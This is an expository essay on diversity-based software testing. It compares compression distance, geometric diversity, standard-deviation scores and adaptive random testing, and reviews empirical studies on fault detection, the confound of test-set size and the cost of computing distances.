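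Suppose x compresses to 100 bytes and y to 120. If they have a lot in common, the joined string might compress to 130 bytes, and the distance is 30/120 = 0.25. If they have almost nothing in common, it might compress to 215 bytes, and the distance is 115/120, or about 0.96.

Cohen and Vitányi extended this to a whole collection of strings X, which may include repeats. They first define

NCD₁(X) = (C(X) − min C(x)) / max C(X without x),

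where the minimum and maximum run over the strings x in X. The NCD of the collection is the largest value of NCD₁ for X or any part of it with at least two strings. Twenty strings have more than a million such parts, so Cohen and Vitányi suggest a greedy shortcut:

1. Start with the whole collection.
2. For each string, compress the collection without that string.
3. Discard the string whose removal leaves the largest compressed size.
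4. Repeat until only two strings are left.
5. Take the largest NCD₁ found along the way as the score.

Suppose three strings each compress to 100 bytes, and two of them are near copies of each other. All three together compress to 200 bytes. Removing the third string leaves 105 bytes, while removing either near copy leaves 195, so the procedure discards one of the near copies. NCD₁ is 100/195, or 0.51, for all three strings and 95/100, or 0.95, for the remaining two. The score is the larger value, 0.95, so including the extra near copy doesn't change it.

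Feldt and colleagues apply this score to the inputs, outputs or execution traces of a test set and call it the test set diameter. The three versions are input diameter, output diameter and trace diameter. To select tests, they run the removal procedure on a large pool until it shrinks to the size they want.

The score favors longer inputs because they have more room to differ. When the researchers let lengths vary, the procedure almost always kept the longest inputs, and the rank correlation between an input's length and the order of selection was between 0.93 and 0.96 on three programs. They removed this effect by limiting the pool to inputs within 10% of a target length. The choice of compressor can matter too. Some of the fast compressors they tried do not compress strings shorter than 128 bytes, so two identical 50-byte strings get a distance of (100 − 50)/50 = 1, the value for strings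 with nothing in common. Even when the score works well, a tester cannot easily tell from it what makes two tests different, as they could with a measure such as output size. Selection is also slow, taking 40 to 60 minutes on a 2012 laptop for a pool of 1,000 inputs of a couple of hundred bytes.

### Geometric diversity

For images, Aghababaeyan and colleagues began with the feature vectors from VGG-16 and rescaled every feature so that its smallest value became 0 and its largest became 1. This keeps features with a wide range from dominating the others, as the price did in the earlier example. They then placed the vectors in a matrix V with one row per image. The geometric diversity of a set S is

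G(S) = det(V Vᵀ),

where Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped, so that each entry of V Vᵀ is the dot product of two images' vectors. The determinant, det, equals the squared volume of the slanted box whose edges are the vectors. With two vectors the box is a parallelogram, and its area shrinks as the vectors turn towards each other.

Take two vectors of length 1 with an angle φ between them. The dot product of each vector with itself is 1, and their dot product with each other is cos φ. The determinant is therefore

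1 × 1 − cos φ × cos φ = sin²φ.

Two feature vectors of length 1 score about 0.03 at an angle of 10 degrees, 0.5 at 45 degrees and 1 at 90 degrees. Rescaling the features does not make the vectors equally long, however. If they have lengths a and b and the angle between them is φ, the score is a²b² sin²φ, so a set can also score higher because its images have larger feature values.

Adding an image to a set multiplies the score by the squared distance from the new vector to the nearest linear combination of the existing ones, so near copies lower the score sharply. For vectors of length 1, adding one that is 10 degrees from a vector already in the set multiplies the score by at most 0.03, however different the other images are. The score also depends on relations among three or more images that cannot be found by comparing pairs. If three vectors of length 1 lie in one plane at 0, 45 and 90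 degrees, every pair scores at least 0.5, but the three together span no volume and score 0.

A set's score is zero if any two of its images have identical feature vectors, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues delete duplicates first. The score is also zero if the set has more images than features, because vectors with 512 features cannot point in more than 512 independent directions. To score larger sets, the researchers propose taking the features from the deepest layer of VGG-16 that has enough independent ones. The determinant can also grow too large for a computer to store. Two hundred vectors of length 10, all at right angles, have a determinant of 10⁴⁰⁰, but ordinary computer arithmetic cannot represent numbers above about 10³⁰⁸. The researchers therefore use the logarithm of the determinant, which leaves the ranking of the sets unchanged.

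### Standard deviation

A cheaper score uses the same feature vectors but measures how far they spread around their average. The tester calculates the standard deviation of each feature over the set, σ₁ to σₘ for m features, and combines them:

STD(S) = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₘ²).

Aghababaeyan and colleagues point out that this score can rank two sets the wrong way round, giving a set made of two tight, distant groups of similar images a higher score than a set of images that all differ from one another. The four-test sets in the table are an example. Their standard deviations are 26.8 for 0, 24, 48, 72; 38.4 for 0, 20, 60, 100; and 49.5 for 0, 1, 99, 100. The sum over all pairs gives the same order because the square of the STD score equals the sum of the squared pairwise distances divided by n², where n is the number of tests.

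Geometric diversity does not have this problem. Four vectors of length 1 score 0.03², or about 0.0009, if they form two pairs at right angles to each other, with the vectors in each pair 10 degrees apart. Four vectors that are all at right angles score 1.

A score based on variance can also fall when a tester adds tests. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a score for a network's internal activity, where two inputs drive a neuron to +10 and −10, so the variance is 100. Adding two inputs that drive it to +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, although the larger set contains the original tests and might be better at finding faults. Geometric diversity can also fall when the new vector is close to the existing ones. The exact NCD of a collection cannot fall, because it is a maximum over all subsets of the collection.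 But it can rise just because the collection is larger, so none of these scores can be used to compare sets of different sizes fairly.

### A check on images with known classes

Before testing whether any of these scores were related to faults, Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked whether they rose when a set of images became more varied. Their image collections have ten classes each. Cifar-10, for example, contains small colour photographs of things such as deer and trucks. They drew 20 sets of 100 images, all from a single class, and scored each set. They then replaced half of the images in each set with images from a second class, scored the sets again, and went on adding classes in equal shares until each set covered all ten. Each set stayed at 100 images, so only the mix changed.

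Geometric diversity rose with every added class in all the datasets the researchers tested. The standard-deviation score also rose overall, but dipped slightly at seven classes on MNIST and between nine and ten classes on Cifar-10. NCD hardly changed, with an average between 0.9895 and 0.9913 whatever the number of classes, and computing it for one set of 100 images took about an hour. The researchers had already picked the best of several compressors, and switching from features to the raw MNIST images did not help. They dropped NCD from the rest of their study.

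They suspect that the combination of features and compressor was at fault rather than the idea itself, and the formula supports this. Compressors look for repeated sequences of bytes, but the features of two similar images may have values such as 0.731 and 0.729, which are close as numbers but are not repeats. If a compressor finds nothing in common between n strings that each compress to size c, NCD₁ is (nc − c)/((n − 1)c), which is 1 for any n. A set of a hundred deer images and a set with ten classes would then both score close to 1, as they did.

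The check assumes that a set with more classes is more diverse. Kim and colleagues criticise an earlier study for a similar assumption. That study judged scores by whether they ranked test sets in a predetermined order, which Kim and colleagues argue does not always hold. Here the assumption seems safe for the step from one class to ten, since few people would call a hundred deer more varied than a mixture of animals and vehicles. It is weaker for the step from nine classes to ten, because a hundred images from nine classes already vary a great deal and one set of ten trucks may be more varied than another. The small dips in the standard-deviation score therefore count less against it than NCD's failure to respond at all.

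### What the representation leaves out

NCD's result on images depended as much on the form of the data as on the formula, and the same is true of much simpler distances. Elgendy and colleagues compared two Java test scripts that check how a program prints fractions, one using −1/2 and the other 0/1. The edit distance between the scripts was 13. They then renamed some variables in the second script and added comments, without changing what the test does, and the distance rose to 69.

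They repeated the comparison on bytecode, the compact instructions that a Java compiler produces from the script. Bytecode contains no comments or local variable names, so both versions of the second test became identical, and each was at distance 2 from the first test. Bytecode is the better choice here for a tester who cares about what tests do. But the distance of 2 may be too small. The tests differ only in the instructions that load the numbers, yet if the program has a fault that affects only negative fractions, the first test can find it and the second cannot.

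A feature vector also affects which differences between images count. It comes from a network trained to tell categories of photographs apart, so differences that help with that task are likely to count for more than others. The vectors are the same whichever network is under test. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), in *A Highly Efficient Diversity-based Input Selection for DNN Improvement Using VLMs*, consider this an advantage because the score remains reliable when the network under test is inaccurate. It also means that a set of images gets the same score for two networks with entirely different weaknesses.

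Their own score, concept-based diversity, replaces the features with words. It uses a vision-language model, which is trained on pairs of images and captions and can place pictures and phrases in a common space. The phrases closest to an image become its concepts, and a set scores highly when its images have varied concepts. On three networks with their image collections, the score correlated strongly with geometric diversity for sets of 1% to 10% of the test images, and it was 2.5 to 35 times faster to calculate. The two scores therefore rank sets similarly, but this doesn't mean that either ranking is the right one for finding faults. Testers can inspect words more easily than 512 unnamed numbers, but a difference that none of the available phrases describes has no effect on the score.

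## Do diverse test sets find more faults in ordinary programs?

Researchers mostly report that more diverse test sets are more likely to detect faults, and Elgendy and colleagues call this a common finding in their 2023 survey. They searched four databases, which returned 2,837 papers, and two team members separately judged whether each paper used a similarity measure to choose or assess tests. They excluded 58 papers on adaptive random testing because another survey already covers it, and kept 144 papers, the oldest from 2005.

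The programs in these papers include command-line tools, code libraries, web and mobile apps, databases and compilers. The 2025 update by Elgendy and colleagues sorts 167 papers into 11 testing problems, such as generating tests, ordering them and shrinking large suites. The papers use 79 similarity measures, and few test the same measure on the same problem, so their results are hard to combine. The update is a mapping study and does not average the results. Researchers who propose a technique also have more reason to publish when it works. The size of the effect therefore has to come from individual experiments.

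### Diversity and code coverage

Feldt and colleagues tried test set diameter, their compression-based score, on four programs. They tested about 11,500 lines of Java in each of JEuclid, which draws mathematical equations, and ROME, which reads news feeds. NanoXML is a 1,630-line Java library that reads XML files, and Replace is the 538-line C program that finds and replaces text. The researchers generated inputs at random and calculated diversity from the inputs alone.

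For the three Java programs, they first asked whether more diverse test sets run more of the code. They put the pool of inputs through the removal procedure, which discards the least distinctive input at each step, and divided the inputs into ten bands of 100 according to when they were removed. To make a test set, they picked a band at random and drew inputs from it at random. They did this 100 times for each of three set sizes, and calculated Spearman's ρ between a set's diameter and the share of the program's instructions that it ran:

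| Inputs per set | JEuclid | NanoXML | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 25 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.82 |

Most of these correlations are moderate. They are with coverage, not faults, so they only indirectly support the claim that diversity correlates with fault detection. They are probably also higher than a tester would see among ordinary random sets, because sampling from bands widens the range of diversity scores.

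Input length is a more serious problem. Test set diameter favours long inputs, and a long input also gives the program more to process. Length could therefore raise both diameter and coverage even if variety had no effect. Since the removal procedure keeps the longest inputs, the ten bands must have largely separated the inputs by length. The researchers calculated the correlations before they controlled for length, so some of the association may come from length alone.

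Test-set size can mislead in the same way, because larger sets had larger diameters and also ran more code. On ROME, average coverage rose from 25.4% for sets of 10 inputs to 28.5% for sets of 50. Feldt and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating a separate correlation for each size.

### Does test-set size need controlling?

Researchers usually control for test-set size by comparing sets of equal size, but Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) argue in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* that this can produce misleading correlations. (This is not the Chen who devised adaptive random testing.) Chen and colleagues reviewed four earlier studies that reached contradictory conclusions about coverage and mutation scores. In one, Inozemtseva and Holmes drew 31,000 random test sets from the suites of five Java projects. Coverage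 correlated moderately to strongly with the share of mutants killed when they ignored size, but only negligibly to moderately among sets of the same size. In another, Gopinath and colleagues compared the complete suites of 250 projects and found a strong correlation. Adding size to their model did not improve it.

Part of the contradiction is mathematical. If a program has one known fault, a test set either detects it or does not. The ordinary correlation between a yes-or-no result and a score that follows a bell curve cannot reach 1. Its maximum is

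r_max = exp(−z²/2) / √(2πp(1 − p)),

where p is the share of test sets that detect the fault, and z is the point on a standard bell curve that a share p of values exceeds. The maximum is 0.80 when half the sets detect the fault, and 0.58 when 90% or 10% of them do.

Fixing the size of the test sets often pushes the proportion that detect a fault close to 0 or 1, which limits how high the correlation can be. In one pool of 6,068 tests, 23 detect a particular real fault. A random set containing a tenth of the pool detects the fault 91% of the time, so the highest possible correlation is 0.56. The observed correlation between mutation score and detection was 0.31, more than half of that maximum. When the size varied between 0 and 20% of the pool, the correlation was 0.70. For another fault, which only one test could detect, the correlation was 0.39 with varying sizes and between 0.57 and 0.70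 with fixed ones. If size were simply a confounder, fixing it should have lowered the correlation for both faults.

Chen and colleagues also object that nobody creates tests by drawing a fixed number at random from a pool. Developers write tests to check a new feature or reproduce a bug, and the test set grows as they do. Pursuing coverage may therefore find more faults partly by making the test set larger, in which case a researcher who holds size constant removes part of the effect.

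Their own method still compares sets of equal size, but without relying on correlations. They built each set by adding tests that covered something new, and at every step compared it with a random set of the same size. On 231 real faults in Java programs, sets chosen for coverage or mutation score detected more faults than random sets did. Coverage did at least as well as mutation score until the tests had covered everything they could.

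A weak correlation between diversity and fault detection among test sets of equal size is poor evidence against the correlation claim, because nearly all the sets, or nearly none, may have found the fault. The selection claim doesn't have this problem, because it compares two ways of using the same testing budget.

### Selecting for diversity instead of at random

Feldt and colleagues tested selection by choosing inputs from a pool of 250, either with their removal procedure or at random. They measured coverage against what a greedy procedure could reach by repeatedly adding the input that runs the most new code. A tester can't use that procedure without running every input first, so it serves as an upper limit. They then repeated the experiment with a pool of inputs between 90 and 110 bytes long, to find out how much of the gain came from length. The average number of inputs needed to reach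 95% of the limit was:

| Program | Diverse, any length | Random, any length | Diverse, about 100 bytes | Random, about 100 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEuclid | 6.8 | 39.2 | 40.9 | 135.3 |
| NanoXML | 8.7 | 43.1 | 19.4 | 38.2 |
| ROME | 3.0 | 13.1 | 21.7 | 51.0 |

Diverse sets were 77% to 83% smaller than random ones when input length could vary, and 49% to 70% smaller when it could not. So length explains some of the gain, but diversity still helps among inputs of similar length. The advantage faded at large enough target lengths, because each input could run much of the program by itself and a random choice was nearly as good.

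These savings are less impressive than they look. With inputs of about 100 bytes, the limit was only about a third of the instructions in NanoXML and ROME and 47% of those in JEuclid, and no method of choosing from the pool could reach the rest of the code. A person may also need as much time to check three long inputs as 22 short ones, so Feldt and colleagues recommend comparing methods by coverage per byte.

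They tested fault detection only on Replace, a program with 32 seeded faults. It takes a search pattern, a text and a replacement. The pattern largely determines which code runs, so they controlled only its length, keeping it between 9 and 11 bytes. Diverse sets needed 45% fewer inputs than random ones to find 95% of the faults that the pool could reveal, and the reduction was as low as 27% at other detection levels. A greedy procedure given the faults that each input revealed did much better than both. This result supports the selection claim directly, but it comes from one small program whose seeded faults may be easy to detect. The researchers conclude only that sets with a larger diameter "may have better fault-finding ability".

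Elgendy tested the claim on more programs, using test suites that Randoop and EvoSuite had generated for Java projects. Randoop builds tests from random sequences of calls and doesn't shrink its suites afterwards, while EvoSuite searches for tests that cover the code and then removes unnecessary ones. Elgendy measured the distance between the texts of the test scripts, removed tests from the closest pairs, and compared the mutation score of the remaining suite with that of a suite reduced at random. He published this work in 2024 and included it in his 2025 thesis.

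The diverse suites had higher mutation scores in more than 70% of cases, but the results differed between projects. Diverse suites did better with both tools on the Cli project, only with EvoSuite on Csv, and only with Randoop on Time. On Lang, random reduction was better with both tools. Of the five distances tested, normalised compression distance, the measure behind test set diameter, preserved fault detection best on average.

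In one case, Elgendy could remove up to 99% of a Randoop suite without lowering its mutation score. He attributes this to the redundancy of Randoop's suites. If a suite contains hundreds of near copies of one test and a single test unlike them, random reduction will probably discard the unusual test, while reduction by distance will probably keep it. Selecting for diversity helps less when a tool has already removed the near copies. Elgendy also tried a faster method that avoids comparing every pair of tests, but the pairwise method had higher mutation scores in 72% to 95% of cases.

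### Diversity against coverage in industrial systems

Testers who have a model of the program or can run it need not choose tests at random. *Achieving scalable model-based testing through test case diversity* (Hemmati, Arcuri and Briand, 2013) compared selecting tests for diversity with selecting them at random or for coverage, on two industrial systems with real faults. In model-based testing, engineers describe a system as a state machine, a set of states and the transitions between them. For a phone, the states might be "idle" and "in a call". An event called a trigger, such as an incoming call, causes a transition, and a condition called a guard may also have to hold. A tool then generates test paths that together follow every transition.

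The tool can generate more tests than a company can practically run. One of the two systems was the core of a video-conferencing product, where each test took one to five minutes and needed four machines. The other was a safety monitor in a control system.

| | Video conferencing | Safety monitor |
|---|---|---|
| States in the model | 11 | 70 |
| Transitions | 70 | 349 |
| Tests generated | 59 | 281 |
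| Real faults the tests could detect | 4 | 15 |
| Chance that a random test from the suite fails | 73% | 26% |

The researchers tried 320 versions of diversity-based selection, combining four ways of describing a test, eight similarity functions and ten search methods. The version that did best over the two systems described each test by its states, triggers and guards. Its similarity function resembled Jaccard's but gave more weight to what two tests had in common. To choose n tests, it worked as follows:

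1. Start with n tests drawn at random from the suite.
2. Give each test a 1/n chance of being swapped for another random test.
3. Keep the new set unless its average similarity is higher than that of the old one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and stop after scoring 10,000 sets.

On the safety monitor, 40 diverse tests found all 15 faults in every run. Random selection and the best coverage-based method both sometimes missed faults, even with 140 tests. The coverage-based method repeatedly added the test that reached the most new states, triggers and guards. With small sets, diverse selection found 80% to 110% more faults than random selection and 15% to 45% more than the coverage-based method. It needed 50% to 80% fewer tests than either method to find the same number of faults.

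The three methods performed practically the same on the video-conferencing system. Because 73% of its tests fail, almost any selection will find most of the faults. The diverse sets found 85% of the faults on average with only four tests, and all three methods found nearly all of them with more than ten. Diversity gave more consistent results, which reduced the risk of an unlucky selection.

Hemmati and colleagues tested whether the gain depended on the safety monitor's high failure rate by removing tests from its suite until between 1% and 25% of the remaining tests would fail. Diverse selection was never worse than the other methods, but its advantage was small at the lowest rates. These simulated suites kept the original faults and the pattern of which tests detected them. That pattern might be different in a real system with rare failures.

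This study gives the strongest evidence here for the selection claim, because it uses real faults and compares diversity with a serious alternative. But the researchers tried 320 diversity methods and only eight coverage methods, then compared the best of each on the same faults they had used to pick the best diversity method. This favours diversity, since the best of many methods will owe part of its rank to luck. The winner ranked high on both systems, sixth on the safety monitor and eighteenth on the video system, so its success was not limited to one of them. An earlier method from another group, which also selects dissimilar tests, ranked 111th and 127th on the same systems. Choosing dissimilar tests therefore does not guarantee a large gain unless they are described and compared in a suitable way.

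An earlier study by the same group suggests why it worked. On one industrial system, tests that revealed the same fault were similar, and tests that revealed different faults mostly fell into separate groups. Avoiding similar tests therefore helped avoid finding the same fault repeatedly.

The 2013 study also shows how test-set size can mislead. As the researchers selected more tests, the average similarity within the set rose, and so did the share of faults found. A straight line accounted for more than 90% of the variation on both systems until nearly all the faults had been found. Both numbers rose because the sets grew. Each added test tends to resemble some test already in the set, and on the safety monitor, going from 15 tests to 35 raised the share of faults found from 73% to over 99%. The relationship therefore doesn't show that less diverse sets find more faults, and it is not evidence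 for or against the correlation claim. Hemmati and colleagues use it to decide when adding more tests is no longer worthwhile.

### Putting diverse tests first

Companies often rerun a whole suite after every change to a program. In that case the tester only has to decide the order, so that the tests find faults early. The usual score for an order is the average percentage of faults detected, or APFD. For n tests and m faults, it is

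APFD = 1 − (T₁ + … + Tₘ)/(nm) + 1/(2n),

where Tᵢ is the position of the first test that reveals fault i. Suppose ten tests can reveal four faults. An order that first reveals them at positions 1, 2, 2 and 5 scores 0.80, and one that does so at positions 1, 3, 6 and 10 scores 0.55.

*Comparing white-box and black-box test prioritization* (Henard, Papadakis and colleagues, 2016) compared white-box and black-box methods for ordering tests. White-box methods use the program's code, for example by recording which lines each test runs, while black-box methods use only information such as the inputs. Two diversity-based methods were among the best black-box methods, including test set diameter applied to the inputs. Combinatorial interaction testing, which tries to cover combinations of input settings early, did equally well.

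The fault detection rates of black-box and white-box methods differed by at most 4%. In a suite of 100 tests, an APFD gap of 0.04 means that the better order reaches a fault four tests sooner on average. After the first 10% of the tests, at least 60% of the faults found had been found by both kinds of method. The results held over several releases of the programs. This is good evidence that testers without access to the source code lose little by ordering tests by diversity, though it doesn't show that diversity beats coverage.

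Elgendy ordered the tests for 67 classes in seven Java projects and found that orders based on coverage detected faults 2.8% to 3.5% better than orders based on the diversity of the test scripts' bytecode. The coverage orders took 6.5 to 8.3 times as long to compute, and the tester also had to record which code each test ran. Elgendy also compared diversity in the scripts' bytecode with diversity in their text. Using bytecode improved fault detection by 2.3% to 7.8% and was at least 2.5 times faster, but this comparison is between two diversity measures, so it doesn't show that diverse tests find more faults than other tests.

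Coverage did better here than in the study by Hemmati and colleagues, perhaps because it contained more information. Elgendy measured which code the tests ran. Hemmati and colleagues were selecting tests before anyone had run them, so they could only measure coverage of the model.

Elgendy then asked whether the result depended on how hard the faults were to detect. He calls mutants that survive most tests stubborn. Coverage remained strong on easy and moderately stubborn mutants, but selection by diversity needed up to 46% fewer tests for the most stubborn ones. Diversity in bytecode worked particularly well.

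The leap-year function suggests how this could happen. Any single year gives full coverage, so coverage gives no reason to prefer one year over another for the second test. A measure that compares the tests themselves treats 1900 and 2023 as different, but doesn't show which one matters. In Elgendy's suites, the tests that killed stubborn mutants made up 2% to 25% of the total but revealed up to 88% of the real faults.

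## Is the gain worth its cost at realistic failure rates?

Adaptive random testing needs at best about half as many tests as random testing, but choosing each one takes time. Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive Random Testing: An Illusion of Effectiveness?*, argued that this time usually outweighs the savings from running fewer tests. They ran nearly ten trillion tests on 3,727 mutants, the largest experiment on the method at that time, and concluded that it is "of little use in most situations" without drastic improvement.

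They complained that earlier studies drew their evidence from simulations or from programs with unreasonably high failure rates, and that researchers counted the tests needed to find a failure but ignored the time needed to choose them. The 2001–2017 papers that Huang and colleagues surveyed support both complaints. Seventy of them simulated failing regions, and in 39 of those the lowest failure rate was either 0.001 or 0.0005. Only one of the 70 went as low as 0.00001. Of the 131 papers that ran any simulation or experiment, about 8% measured the total time to the first failure.

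Biagiola, Feldt and Tonella (2024), in *Adaptive Random Testing with Q-grams*, recount the most striking result from 2011, which concerns a small program that classifies a triangle from the lengths of its sides. One of the program's mutants has an estimated failure rate of 0.0000151, so random testing needs about 66,000 tests to catch it. Adaptive random testing needed a similar number, with no statistically significant difference, but it took 47.7 minutes on average, compared with 10.3 milliseconds for random testing.

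### What choosing a test costs

With 10 candidates per step, choosing the second test takes 10 distance calculations, choosing the third takes 20, and so on. The total for n tests is

10 × (1 + 2 + … + (n − 1)) = 5n(n − 1).

A hundred tests need 49,500 distance calculations, a thousand need about 5 million, and 66,000 need about 22 billion. Over 47.7 minutes, that works out to roughly 0.13 microseconds per calculation, nearly as long as the 0.16 microseconds or so that random testing spent on each run of the triangle program.

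The same arithmetic gives a break-even point. At failure rate θ, random testing needs 1/θ tests on average, and the best possible spacing needs N = 1/(2θ). Spacing then saves N runs and costs 5N(N − 1) distances. It pays when

5(N − 1) × (time per distance) < time per run.

The left side is the average time spent choosing one test, so spacing pays only if choosing a test takes less time than running one. If a distance takes 0.1 microseconds, the running time has to exceed these values:

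| Failure rate | Tests with ideal spacing | Distances per test | Running time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 245 | 0.02 ms |
| 0.001 | 500 | 2,495 | 0.25 ms |
| 0.0001 | 5,000 | 24,995 | 2.5 ms |
| 0.00001 | 50,000 | 249,995 | 25 ms |

For the triangle mutant, a run would have to take about 165,000 times as long as a distance calculation, which Arcuri and Briand thought highly unlikely in practice. However, many programs take longer than 25 milliseconds to start, so the objection is weaker for whole applications than for small functions that a tester can call directly.

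The table assumes that spacing halves the number of tests. The fixed-size candidate set method saved less than that in the simulations at a failure rate of 0.001, so to break even, choosing a test could take at most 58% as long as running one when the failing inputs form a block, 28% for a strip and 8% for points. The formula also treats N, the number of tests, as fixed. N varies from run to run, and because the time spent choosing tests grows with N², long runs add more to the average than short runs save.

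A tester can avoid most of this overhead by running only a few tests, so Arcuri and Briand also measured the chance that a set of 15 to 50 tests finds a failure. Adaptive random testing did slightly better than random testing, but the chance stayed low with both. At the triangle mutant's failure rate, fifty random tests have a 0.075% chance of finding a failure, and preventing every overlap between them would add about three chances in ten million. For any larger gain, tests would have to land more often where the failures are.

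### How costly can a better method be?

Böhme and Paul (2014), in *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*, ask the same question about every systematic method. They divide the input space into groups in which either every input reveals the same fault or none reveals any. Their ideal method tests each group exactly once, in random order. Each of its tests takes c times as long as a random one, counting the time to choose, run and check it. They ask how large c can be before random testing becomes the better use of the same time.

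They first set a goal of reaching groups that make up a share x of the input space. If there are k equally large groups, the ideal method needs xk tests. Random testing keeps hitting groups it has already reached, so it needs about k × ln(1/(1 − x)). The two take equally long when

c = ln(1/(1 − x)) / x,

which is 2.0 for 80% of the input space, 2.6 for 90% and 4.7 for 99%. Groups of unequal size can make random testing slower, because it seldom lands in the small ones. For groups of any size, Böhme and Paul proved that c can be no larger than roughly

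1 / (ex(1 − x)),

where e is 2.718. This comes to 2.3 for 80%, 4.1 for 90% and 37 for 99%. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic method that aims for 90% must take less than 41 milliseconds per test. Above that limit random testing is faster on average for every program. Below it the answer depends on the program, and a real method has less room than the ideal one, because it doesn't know the groups and will test some of them twice and miss others.

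This fits the factor-of-two limit on spacing. If only one of the k groups fails and the tester stops at the first failure, the ideal method needs (k + 1)/2 tests on average and random testing needs k, so c can be at most about 2. The higher limits apply when the tester wants to reach nearly every group, which takes much longer with random testing.

The second goal is to find as many faults as possible in a fixed time. In their example, 15 of 1,000 equal groups each reveal a different fault, and a systematic test takes twice as long as a random one. In the time needed for 800 random tests, the systematic method finds 6 faults on average and random testing finds 8.2. Both average 12 faults in the time needed for 1,600 random tests. By 2,000, the systematic method has found all 15, and random testing about 13. A slower method that avoids repeats therefore finds more faults only if testing runs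 long enough.

Böhme and Paul keep c constant, though they note that analysis may take longer as testing goes on. The fixed-size candidate set method is an extreme case, since it computes 90 distances to choose its tenth test and 9,990 to choose its thousandth. It can start out faster than random testing and later become slower, when the advantage of avoiding repeats should be largest.

### Artificial faults and real ones

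One of the studies that Arcuri and Briand criticised came from Bertrand Meyer's group at ETH Zurich, which had extended adaptive random testing to object-oriented programs, where the inputs are objects. The extended version, ARTOO, measures the distance between two objects by comparing their types, the values they store and the other objects they refer to. ARTOO needed fewer tests than random testing to find the first fault but took 1.6 times as long on average.

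In *Testing insights*, Meyer replied that his group had reported this overhead openly, but he accepted the main point, writing that "what counts is total time". He rejected the charge that all earlier work relied on simulations or unreasonably high failure rates. His group looks for existing faults in released software, which it can do because the programs contain contracts. These are conditions that programmers wrote into the code and that the program checks automatically as it runs.

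Meyer then criticised the 2011 study in turn. It used mutants of 11 programs, and its analysis of the shapes of failing regions used the 780 mutants that were hardest to detect. Meyer argued that mutation tools mostly produce slips, such as a plus sign in place of a minus, that a compiler or a simple test would catch. He said the important faults come from errors in a programmer's reasoning, which in his experience the tools don't produce, though he knew of no good empirical studies on the question. Later evidence on how well mutants represent real bugs is mixed but mostly favourable.

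The objection is fair against conclusions about how often failing regions form blocks or strips, since mutants and real faults could differ there. It matters less for the argument about computing time, which depends only on the failure rate and two running times. If real faults are subtler than mutants, they may well have lower failure rates too, and a tester would then have to run more tests and compute many more distances. Meyer's own figure also supports the argument, because ARTOO lost time on real faults in real software.

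Real faults are still uncommon in this literature. By the end of 2017, Huang and colleagues counted more than 55 studies of adaptive random testing that used artificial faults and 12 that identified real ones.

### Cheaper ways to spread tests

Most of the computation goes into comparing each candidate with every earlier test. The simplest remedy is forgetting, which compares candidates with only some of the earlier tests. If the method uses just the last 50 tests, choosing 1,000 tests takes about 490,000 distance calculations instead of 5 million, and the computation per test stops growing. But a new test may land next to an older one that the method no longer checks.

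Mirroring applies to numeric inputs. The tester divides the input space into equal parts, chooses spread-out tests in one part, and copies each of them to the matching position in the others. With four parts, 1,000 tests require only 250 choices and about 311,000 distances. The number of distances still grows with the square of the number of tests, but it is 16 times smaller than without mirroring.

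Other researchers store the earlier tests in a tree, so they usually search only a few branches to find the nearest one, though in the worst case they still visit every test. *SWFC-ART*, a variant from 2021, uses an approximate search instead, because real programs often have many inputs as well as low failure rates, and its designers expected approximation to help most when there are many inputs.

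Two newer methods stop comparing tests in pairs altogether. Barus, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *A Cost-Effective Random Testing Method for Programs with Non-Numeric Inputs*, count the categories in which two inputs differ, as Chen and colleagues did for the UNIX utilities. For a payment system, the categories might be "unit type", "customer type" and "status", each with a few possible choices. The method picks the candidate with the largest total distance to all earlier tests. It can find that total without looking at the tests again, because it keeps a tally of how often each choice has come up:

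total distance = Σᵢ (n − sᵢ),

where n is the number of earlier tests and sᵢ is the number of them that made the same choice as the candidate in category i. Suppose the earlier tests are an accepted cheque from a business and a rejected credit payment from a private person. The candidate is an accepted delivery of goods to a business. No earlier test shares its unit type, one shares its customer type and one shares its status, so the total is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. Choosing a test takes the same time however many came before.

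Barus and colleagues tried the method on 14 C programs with 310 faulty versions, almost all of them artificial. It needed significantly fewer tests than random testing on ten programs and significantly more on one, a collision-warning program. The other three showed no significant difference. Generating tests took 2.0 to 8.1 times as long as with random testing. A version that used forgetting found faults about as well but took 4.7 to 2,102 times as long as random testing. The extreme case was grep, a tool that searches text for a pattern. Generating 10,000 grep inputs took 0.011 seconds with random testing, 0.064 with the method and 23 with forgetting. Running all 10,000 would take about 3 seconds, less than forgetting took to generate them, even though its generation time also grows only in proportion to the number of tests.

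The researchers did not study very low failure rates, and for six of the programs they discarded any mutant that survived 100,000 random tests. A tester also has to define the categories, which takes time and some understanding of the program.

Biagiola and colleagues avoid that work by keeping counts of short sequences instead. For strings, their method works as follows:

1. Count every pair of neighbouring characters in the tests run so far.
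2. Draw several random candidates.
3. Add each candidate's pairs to the counts in turn, and calculate the entropy of the result.
4. Run the candidate that gives the highest entropy, and keep its pairs in the counts.

Entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each pair's share of all pairs, and it is highest when all pairs are equally common. Suppose the tests so far are "aba", "abb" and "bc". They contain "ab" twice and "ba", "bb" and "bc" once each. Adding "abc" would change the counts to 3, 1, 1 and 2, with an entropy of 1.84. Adding "bba" would change them to 2, 2, 2 and 1, with an entropy of 1.95, so the method runs "bba". If the method halves the number of tests, it saves time overall once a test run takes more than about ten times as long as one entropy calculation. This threshold hardly changes with the failure rate.

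The researchers tested the method on a function that checks whether a string reads the same backwards, using a mutant with a failure rate of about 0.001. Random testing needed 985 tests and took 0.10 seconds. Pair counts needed 168 tests but took 0.46 seconds, and the usual method with edit distance needed 252 tests and took 70 seconds. When they added a 10-millisecond delay to the function, pair counts took 3.3 seconds and random testing took 13.5. Pair counts reduced the number of tests by far more than a factor of two, probably because they favoured the kind of string on which this mutant fails. When the researchers shortened the longest allowed string from 1,000 characters to 100, the same mutant's failure rate rose to about 0.01, and pair counts needed more tests than random testing.

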